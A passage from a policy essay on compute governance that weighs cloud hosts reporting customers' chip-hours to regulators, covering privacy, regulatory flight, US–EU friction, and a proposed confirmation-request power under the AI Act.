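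Those records do reveal business plans. A customer who accepts that Amazon counts its chip-hours for billing hasn't agreed to let a government see the count, so Heim and Egan are too quick to argue that controls on cloud computing needn't sacrifice privacy because hosts already collect this data. Their proposals are more careful. They wanted identity checks for customers above a high compute threshold, while hosts would report regional totals for smaller customers every six months. Information would pass only from companies to the government, which would also reduce the risk of competing hosts using it to coordinate.

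They also warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to hosts in countries with lighter rules. That risk is real for a ban on renting chips, but it is probably smaller for a duty to answer questions about hours, because moving a large training run is expensive and an honest developer would gain little from it. A dishonest developer might well move, so the countries with the largest clusters would need similar rules. That cooperation may be hard to get. Newsit notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a European demand for an American host's records could easily become part of that dispute.

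A narrow power would meet many of these objections. A regulator could be allowed to send a host a confirmation request about one named developer, which the host would have to answer without handing over any code, data or weights. The host would be penalized for a false answer. At present, it risks nothing under the AI Act by staying silent about a customer's undeclared run.
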